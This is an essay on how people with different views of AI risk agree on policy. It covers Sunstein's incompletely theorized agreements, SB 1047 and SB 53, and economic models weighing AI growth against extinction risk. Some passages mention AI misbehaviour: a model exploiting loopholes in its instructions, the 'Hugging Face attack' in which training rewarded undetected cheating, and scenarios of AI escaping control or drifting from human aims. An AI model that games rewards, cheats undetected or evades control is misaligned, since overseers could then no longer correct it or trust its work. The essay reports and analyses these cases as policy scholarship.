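People can support the same measure for different reasons. Suppose a law makes AI companies report serious accidents, and complying costs the industry $1 million a year. Someone who fears extinction may support it because a report could give early warning that a model is slipping out of control. Someone who thinks that fear is nonsense may support it because the reports would prevent $5 million of fraud. They may disagree about whether the law is a win-win, since the first person may expect no savings and see the $1 million as the price of safety. Both can still vote for it without conceding anything to each other.

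When people agree on a particular measure but not on the reasons for it, they have what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

### Sunstein's idea

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that a society whose members disagree about basic values can still have law because judges and lawyers usually agree on a result and a modest explanation for it, without settling the deeper theory. In one of his examples, some people support laws protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature itself, some because they want stable ecosystems, and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

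He also describes the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for United States federal courts. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in sentences to crime rates. The commission gave up on a general theory of punishment and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had already been giving.

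In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein describes how people who disagree about an abstraction look for agreement on something more particular. The philosopher John Rawls was more interested in the reverse, where people who disagree about particular cases can share abstract principles. Sunstein accepts that this also happens. For example, most people believe in racial equality and still argue about affirmative action. But an agreement on a principle leaves most questions about how to apply it unanswered. When legislators agree only that a regulation must be "reasonable", officials who took no part in the agreement have to decide what it requires.

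Sunstein lists several advantages, including that people who lose a case lose only that case. Nobody has ruled out their deeper convictions, so they can accept the result and argue again later. Busy people can also decide more cases, and the law can change as new facts come in. He acknowledges that agreement does not make a result good. Everyone might agree on what a ban on work by people under twenty means, but the ban would still be unjust and wasteful.

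Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, and the idea fits politics less well. A judge has to decide who wins the case, but legislators who cannot agree can leave the law as it is. They can also argue openly from grand theories, which American judges usually avoid doing. To reach this kind of agreement, legislators therefore need some reason to act before they settle their argument.

### How Stix and Maas applied it to AI

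Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted people who worry about present harms, such as biased software and surveillance, to cooperate with people who worry about long-term dangers, such as systems that escape human control. They thought an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They considered AI policy urgent because governments had not yet settled how to think about the technology, and early choices are hard to reverse.

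People disagree partly about how probable a harm must be to justify far-reaching action and partly about how to interpret the same evidence. When a present-day model finds a loophole in its instructions, one researcher may see a small version of a problem that could make a far more capable system dangerous, while another sees an ordinary bug. Stix and Maas concede that such disputes may be hard to resolve. But researchers on either side can want companies to publish these failures, since publication helps to fix the bug and provides evidence about whether the problem could become dangerous in more capable systems.

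They mention disagreements about values without developing them. An obvious example is how much weight to give people who have not been born yet. This matters a great deal when deciding whether to spend the next million dollars on preventing discrimination or extinction, but much less when one measure would help prevent both.

Stix and Maas give most attention to tactics, where they think the barriers are often exaggerated. They argue that people focused on the long term should not dismiss present harms as temporary, because surveillance, job losses and military uses could leave a society more vulnerable to later dangers, and these effects will probably grow with AI's abilities. They also argue that rules written now could still be useful for future systems, because research and policy may last longer than people assume.

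They suggest four areas for joint work:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- limits on opaque systems that steer what people see and believe.

People could support the last of these because they dislike advertising companies' power over their users, or because they fear that a future government could use such tools to make its own values permanent.

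Their historical evidence that cooperation helps is thin, since it rests on three cases they selected. They contrast a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003, which they think may have weakened that field's influence, with two successes. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. But the missile-defence scientists also shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence, so their success is better evidence for the value of agreement in general than for the value of agreeing for different reasons.

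### Joint proposals from opposing camps

The debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, produced a clearer test. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, opposed the bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, supported it. Weeks after the governor vetoed it, the two published a joint plan in Time magazine, which also appeared as the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They still disagreed about the bill, but they agreed on four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary promise:

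- A company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, without explaining how it achieved it.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety cases, with sensitive details removed, so that scientists could comment on them. No regulator would have to approve them.
- The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, with SB 1047's text as the starting point.

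Ball and Kokotajlo argue that a public that does not know what companies are building might pass ill-informed laws that do harm, or might fail to act when action is needed. Someone who fears overregulation will care most about the first mistake and someone who fears catastrophe about the second, but disclosure makes both less likely. It also puts little burden on companies, because their plan gives no one the power to stop a release. However, disclosure lowers risk only if somebody acts on the information.

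Kokotajlo and several colleagues went on to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly. It came out in April 2025, the same month that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explained why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. In July 2025 some of the writers from both sides attended a workshop at the research centre CSET and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted an article that both groups revised until they could sign it.

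*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply.

| Both groups agree that | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
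| strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | how likely that is |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | how much the scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | when it will arrive (the *AI 2027* writers' median years are 2030, 2033 and 2035) |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | whether something far more important will follow quickly |
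| nobody has solved alignment, so people need other ways to control AI | whether those other controls would work on strong AGI |
| AI should not run critical systems on its own today | whether it could do so later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| developers should disclose safety measures, admit auditors and protect whistleblowers | nothing stated |
| governments need the expertise to track AI | nothing stated |
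| it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | nothing stated |
| very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | whether automating AI research would cause it |

The last row shows agreement without a shared theory. *AI 2027* warns that automated research could produce superintelligence within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other bottlenecks, such as the need for real-world data, to prevent that. Both call for companies to report new capabilities and safety incidents quickly, because secrecy would make oversight harder whichever forecast is right.

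The article covers economic benefit as well as risk. In it, a writer who expects superintelligence within a decade agrees that companies should generally adopt more AI now. But all five writers were willing to look for common ground, so their agreement is weak evidence of what others in their camps think. They also did not have to say how much delay or expense they would accept for any of these measures.

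Two writers in Breakthrough Journal (2026) are more dismissive of talk about extinction. They have long opposed environmental claims that technology leads to catastrophe, and they see little evidence that AI models act of their own volition. But they still want companies and governments to address real risks. Criminals and governments can do terrible damage with software that has no will of its own, and a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived.

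Their explanation of the Hugging Face attack also points to particular safeguards. They blame impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power, a poorly secured test environment and training that rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. Someone who fears an AI takeover would want to fix all of those things too.

Agreement would break down over alignment research. The Breakthrough writers call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to models that follow harmful instructions and to models that ignore instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan are also sceptical of extinction forecasts, but they support alignment research. A coalition for securing test environments could therefore lose members if the measure also funded alignment research.

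### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The Breakthrough writers also complain that the focus on extinction has diverted time and attention from the ways people could misuse AI. *Big bang, low bar* describes a similar complaint in a *Nature* editorial, which urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. If the complaint is right, people who worry about present harms have a reason to avoid alliances that give extinction more publicity, even when they like the measure.

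Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, with no repeat participants and each sample balanced by ideology and gender. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (existential risks, immediate risks or benefits), while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, and the later studies also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

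Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

In the second study, however, participants who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third study instead found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Judging by that study's reported p-value, the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

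The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines once, while critics also worry about politicians, journalists and funders, whose time and money are limited. Unlike a survey respondent, who can worry about everything, a committee with room for one AI bill this year has to choose between topics. Hoes put the conclusion more carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

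### From SB 1047 to SB 53

People with different concerns tried to write law together on two California bills. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced one of them, SB 1047. Its backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation published the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues, also supported the bill.

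Wiener made concessions before the bill reached the governor. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division to enforce the rules, but legislators replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Business groups still opposed the bill, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called its restrictions "unworkable".

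Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Michigan Public (2024) also reported a concern that stringent rules could burden the state's AI companies in a global race.

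The backers promised in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to keep working on legislation. Newsom set up an expert group led by the computer scientists Jennifer Chayes and Li Fei-Fei and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed the report's recommendations, according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

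| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | the largest and most expensive models | mostly developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plans | write one, follow it and submit it to the attorney general | publish safety protocols |
| Harm caused by a model | the attorney general could hold developers liable | no new liability for the harm itself |
| Shutdown | developers must be able to turn off models they control | no such duty |
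| Outside checks | yearly third-party audits | no audit requirement |
| Computing providers | must also adopt safeguards | no such duty |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | none; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
| Whistleblowers | protected | protected |

SB 53 added a way for companies and the public to report possible safety incidents, according to *California Governor Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill SB 53* (2025). The state's yearly summaries of these reports will start in 2027, as Duquesne Law's *California Governor Signs Groundbreaking Bill on Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures* notes. The bill also set up CalCompute, which SB 1047 had also included.

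In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, described most of its safeguards as requiring companies to have a safety policy, tell the state what it is and follow it. By that account, SB 53 kept much of the vetoed bill. It left out the parts that would have had someone other than the company judge whether its policy was good enough, or made the company pay if the policy failed.

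Newsom's stated reasons explain only part of his change of mind. Most of SB 53's duties, like SB 1047's, apply only to the biggest developers, so it does not address the danger from smaller models. But it burdens companies much less than SB 1047 would have. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was zero could accept this argument, because it is about economic benefit.

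Other supporters had different reasons. More than twenty technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom that similar guardrails at the start of social media could have made children safer, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Economic Security Project praised CalCompute for giving more people access to the computing power needed to develop AI. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, had since proposed with Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. SB 53 assigns most of its duties in a similar way.

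Many companies did not change their position. Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. The bill had a broad coalition behind it, but its supporters still had to outvote its opponents. Wiener had also given up provisions on liability and audits to get a law, so the law resulted partly from concessions and partly from shared support.

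### Objections and replies

Stix and Maas warn that a badly drafted agreement can be too vague to change anything. Everyone can support "responsible AI development" because it commits no one to a particular action. Such an agreement may even do harm by hiding the disagreement without producing a policy. Stix and Maas recommend tying agreements to specific measures, as SB 53 does by naming the kinds of incident that companies must report and setting deadlines.

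A specific measure can still be too weak for the danger. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, is among those who fear that companies will not be ready in time, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Disclosure would show the public that a company was unprepared but would not make it prepare. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gives the usual reply that people disagree about catastrophic risk and that disclosure will give policymakers evidence on whether to go further. This reply works if the evidence arrives before the harm and persuades people who began with different views. Someone who expects a dangerous system within two years has much less reason to accept it than someone who expects one in twenty years.

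Agreements may also break when the measure needs tightening. Suppose published tests show that a model can help design a dangerous virus. A supporter who joined to protect consumers may want a better filter, while one who fears extinction may want the company to stop training larger models. Because they never discussed their reasons, neither may have expected the split. Stix and Maas call such agreements "brittle" for this reason. They add that agreeing early may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.

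Sunstein would reply that leaving the theory open lets people change their minds as facts come in. In California, for example, Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. Outside assessment was one of the things missing from SB 53, although the new framework differs from the compulsory yearly audits in SB 1047. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney cited that week's news about the threat from AI agents, so new evidence does seem to have helped.

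Supporters can also decide in advance what evidence would lead them to tighten a measure. Kapoor and colleagues say they are developing measurements together that would show early which of their two forecasts is coming true. If both sides accepted a measurement before knowing the result, a law could specify which result would trigger stricter rules. Such a law would commit the sceptics to more than disclosure, so some of them might refuse to support it.

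Finally, people who interpret an agreement gain power over what it means. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's plan, a company would announce a major new capability "as measured by the lab's own safety plan". A company that set its threshold high could keep quiet about a worrying model without breaking any rule. Publishing the safety plan would help by letting outsiders see the threshold. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since employees are likely to know what their company chose not to count.

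Legislators could also define the threshold themselves. That would leave companies less room for interpretation, but supporters would then have to agree on a number. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would probably choose a much lower one than someone who expects AI to develop like electricity.

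## Putting growth and extinction on one scale

People can agree on a cheap measure without comparing their reasons for it. When a measure would substantially reduce income to make a disaster less likely, they have to decide how much income a given cut in risk is worth. To do that, they need a common unit for lives and money, and the economists who have priced the tradeoff mostly use the value of a statistical life.

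### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. Suppose a safer road junction cuts the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 residents, and each resident would pay $100 a year for it. The junction saves one life a year on average and the residents would pay $10 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This does not mean that any resident would agree to die for $10 million. Economists estimate the figure from surveys and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

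The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because it adjusts the figure for prices and incomes. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from $10 million for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year of life. He estimates that the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Newer numbers give nearly the same ratio. The department's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million, or $330,000 for each year of life, and consumption per person that year was about $56,000.

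In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its estimates had conveyed more certainty than was justified. It will still count the emissions that a rule prevents while it considers other techniques, as Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* responds that such analysis has always involved uncertainty. A regulator who lists costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes also still has to decide whether the benefits justify the costs, and does so without showing how.

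### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones's paper, which a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), begins with a planner who decides for everyone and can run a powerful AI for T years. While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everybody dies. Consumption ends up at c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the chance that people survive is e^(−δT). Survivors keep that level of consumption for ever. To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. He writes u(c) for the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from consumption c, and gives death a utility of zero. The planner then picks the T that maximises

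e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by the fraction g. It also adds a chance δ of losing everything. Jones measures that loss with v(c), the value of a year of life in years of consumption, which equals u(c) divided by u′(c) × c, where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The expected loss from another year is δ × v(c), so the planner should keep going as long as this is smaller than g and stop when

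v(c) = g/δ.

With v at 6 and AI growth of 10% a year, a yearly extinction risk of 1% is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from growth, so the planner turns the AI on. At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12% and the planner never turns it on. The loss equals the gain at a yearly risk of 1.67%.

If the planner does start, v rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and extra years of life matter more. At 10% growth and 1% risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How much richer people have to be by then depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

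When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, v equals 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57, so the planner stops after four and a half years.

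| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for raising income per person about 54-fold. For comparison, income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If the yearly risk were twice as high, the same planner would not run the AI at all.

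Jones writes that both yearly risks are "completely made up" and that he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The numbers therefore show how sensitive the answer is, but they don't determine which policy is right. Pairing that growth with those risks may also be too favorable to AI, since the danger could come years before the boom. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain in which machines have to take over nearly every weak link before growth speeds up, but an attacker needs to break only one. Suppose that for several years AI brings a yearly risk of 1% and total growth of only 3%. Then g/δ is 3, half of what a year of life is worth today, and only the later boom could justify the risk taken in those years.

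### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

Consumption in Jones's simple model stops growing when the AI stops. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post for the effective altruism community that summarises and extends Jones's paper, the economist Tom Houlden lets consumption grow 2% a year without AI and lets the danger build up over time. With γ just above 1, 10% AI growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in one other case the planner no longer starts it. This is because each year of AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have grown richer even without AI. The change matters much less if AI brings 30% growth, since 2% is small beside that.

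Houlden also modeled a six-month pause, assuming that it would cut the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9% and that AI growth would be 30%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was close to 1 and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger cut. The largest gain was 3.27% of the discounted value of the whole future. Losses were typically around 0.4% and came from reaching the boom half a year later.

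The result was less reliable when the planner could choose how long to pause. Houlden assumed that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. At the 10% rate, a five-year pause would lower it from 1% to about 0.6%. His original table showed that no pause was worthwhile for most of the planners he considered. In August 2025 he added a note saying that the code had picked the best pause among nearby lengths instead of the best overall, and that corrected code finds a pause worthwhile in more cases. The old table is still in the post, and anyone who cites it as evidence that risk-averse people should not pause is relying on the error.

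### The highest risk worth taking

Jones's richer model avoids the invented yearly risks. The planner either adopts AI for good or never does, and adoption brings a single, immediate chance that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Future utility also loses 1% of its weight a year for other reasons. Jones then finds the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still worth it:

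cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with successful AI).

He calculates it for AI that raises growth to 10%, for AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption, and for versions of each that also halve the death rate.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
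| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption barely changes the cutoff when γ is 2 because utility then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American's utility today is 6 units a year, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, the largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% would close half the gap between 6 and 7, after discounting, which lowers the cutoff to 7.1%. With γ at 3, the ceiling is 6.5, ordinary growth closes two-thirds of the gap, and the cutoff is 2.6%. With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption, a result Jones calls unappealing.

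The ceiling may rise as new goods appear. Houlden, crediting the economist Philip Trammell, notes that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone. If AI invents goods unimaginable today, a ceiling estimated from today's goods will be too low, and so will the cutoffs.

Longer life raises the acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the model, the rate at which future life loses value then falls from 2% a year to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of life worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Jones explains that fewer deaths from disease are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Someone killed by cancer or by an AI loses the rest of their life, so a cut in one risk can make up for a rise in the other.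 Extra money offsets the risk less well because it is worth less as people get richer. Jones told SIEPR that the size of the effect from longer life was surprising.

Nearly all of the case for taking a large risk therefore comes from medicine. With γ at 2, the same formula gives a cutoff of 25.8% if AI halves deaths and adds no growth, and adding 10% growth raises the cutoff only to 29.0%. The baseline matters as much here as in a safety test. If a narrower, safe medical AI could halve the death rate, the more dangerous system would add only faster growth, and its cutoff would fall to 4.3%. Someone who wants AI's health benefits therefore has a reason to ask whether those benefits require the most capable systems.

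AI researchers' median estimate of 10% in the AI Impacts survey is roughly double the 4.9% cutoff for growth alone and about a third of the 29.0% cutoff with longer lives. Two people who both accept 10% and a γ of 2 could therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects AI to extend lives dramatically. The comparison is rough because the survey did not ask about extinction alone. A lower discount rate reduces the cutoff if AI brings only wealth and raises it if AI also lengthens lives.

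### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question and get much lower cutoffs. Their preferred case assumes a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it. In that case, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and discussion give 0.28%.) At a γ of 2, the cutoff falls to about one in 87,000.

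Most of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's results and Jones's comes from how they value a year of life. Jones fits his utility function to the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and measure consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be little more than a dollar a year, which nobody could live on. This makes life today look so much better than death that a year of it is worth far more than any government assumes.

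| Risk aversion γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Value of a year of life it implies, in years of consumption | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

The last column uses the same growth and discount rates with Jones's value of life. In the preferred case, each year of life is valued at 430 years of consumption, or about $24 million, compared with the $330,000 that follows from the Transportation Department's figure. Someone who thinks official figures are far too low could defend the 0.28%, but presenting it as what ordinary economics implies about AI would be a mistake.

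Their model also allows for danger that arrives late. An AI might start out sharing people's aims and later drift away from them, or its side effects might build up unnoticed. In the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over decisions. With log utility, the minimum is 42 years. If the danger keeps rising as the economy grows, the planner with a γ of 1.5 never builds the system. The same high value of life distorts these results, though only slightly for log utility.

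The estimates of what society should pay are less sensitive to the assumed value of a year of life. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the figure falls only to about 80%. It is so high because the planner expects 30% growth forever and log utility has no ceiling, so extinction would deprive people of unlimited future wealth. Anyone who doubts either assumption has little reason to accept the figure.

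### How much to spend on safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma* nobody can make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's arrival for granted and asks what share of income society should spend on reducing the danger. If s is that share, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. With $10 million for the remaining years and $56,000 for consumption, it is about 180. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

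He then solves a fuller version. In the baseline, AI brings a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The planner has a γ of 2 and puts no value on future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

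| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Some weight on a future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn ones. The risk, for instance, was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and his modelling suggests at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

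Jones got the idea from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison also gives a reason to doubt his method. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 a person, about a third of annual GDP per person, and Americans gave up far less. But lockdowns could prevent only some of the deaths, and many of the people who died had few years left.

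The 15.8% figure fails a check in dollars. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, lowers each person's chance of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000, less than a third of its cost. Yet the model's recommended spending is 1.6 years of GDP.

The March 2025 draft uses inconsistent units, and Jones's slides from that August repeat the same results. The model treats ten years as one period. Jones counts spending in all ten years when he calculates how much it reduces the risk. But he values life in single years of consumption, so he weighs only one year of sacrifice against it. Counting all ten years divides the value of life in his equation by ten, and the best baseline spending becomes zero. Fewer than one in five of the simulated runs would then justify any spending. Jones's shortcut in the same paper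 spreads the cost correctly. He says that people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, which comes to about 5% of GDP a year if the danger lies within two decades. But the shortcut assumes that the money removes all of the risk.

With the cost counted in full, the equation still gives safety spending of 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk is 10%, the median estimate AI researchers reported, so the correction does not show that society spends enough. The case for heavy spending is strong at that estimate but weak at Jones's baseline of 1%. The correction also lowers the result of his simpler formula, which uses cautious inputs, from 1.8% to 0.18% of income a year over the decade, or roughly $56 billion a year in the United States.

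Jones calls the first $100 billion a year of safety spending easy to justify, which makes it a more useful test. That sum is about $290 a year for each American, or $2,900 over ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by about three in 10,000. Jones's baseline assumes a reduction of only about one in 10,000, but real safety work might do much better, since researchers would presumably start with the most promising projects. To break even, the spending would have to remove about 0.3% of the risk for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, or about 3% for someone who puts it at 1%. Neither requirement seems unreasonable, but nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes.

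### From small risks to large ones

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of dying at work. Estimates of extinction risk from AI are often a hundred or a thousand times larger. Someone who would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000 would not necessarily accept a one-in-ten risk for $1 million.

Jones's utility functions allow for this, but they give very different answers. All three fit the same evidence, that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. If a person's consumption would otherwise stay constant, it would have to roughly double permanently to make up for a 10% chance of immediate death with γ at 1, and triple with γ at 2. With γ at 3, no increase would be enough. The amount people would pay to remove a risk is different from the amount they would need to accept one,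 because they can give up only what they have. With γ at 2, a person already facing a 10% risk would permanently give up 37.5% of consumption to remove it, whereas scaling up the price of small risks gives 60%.

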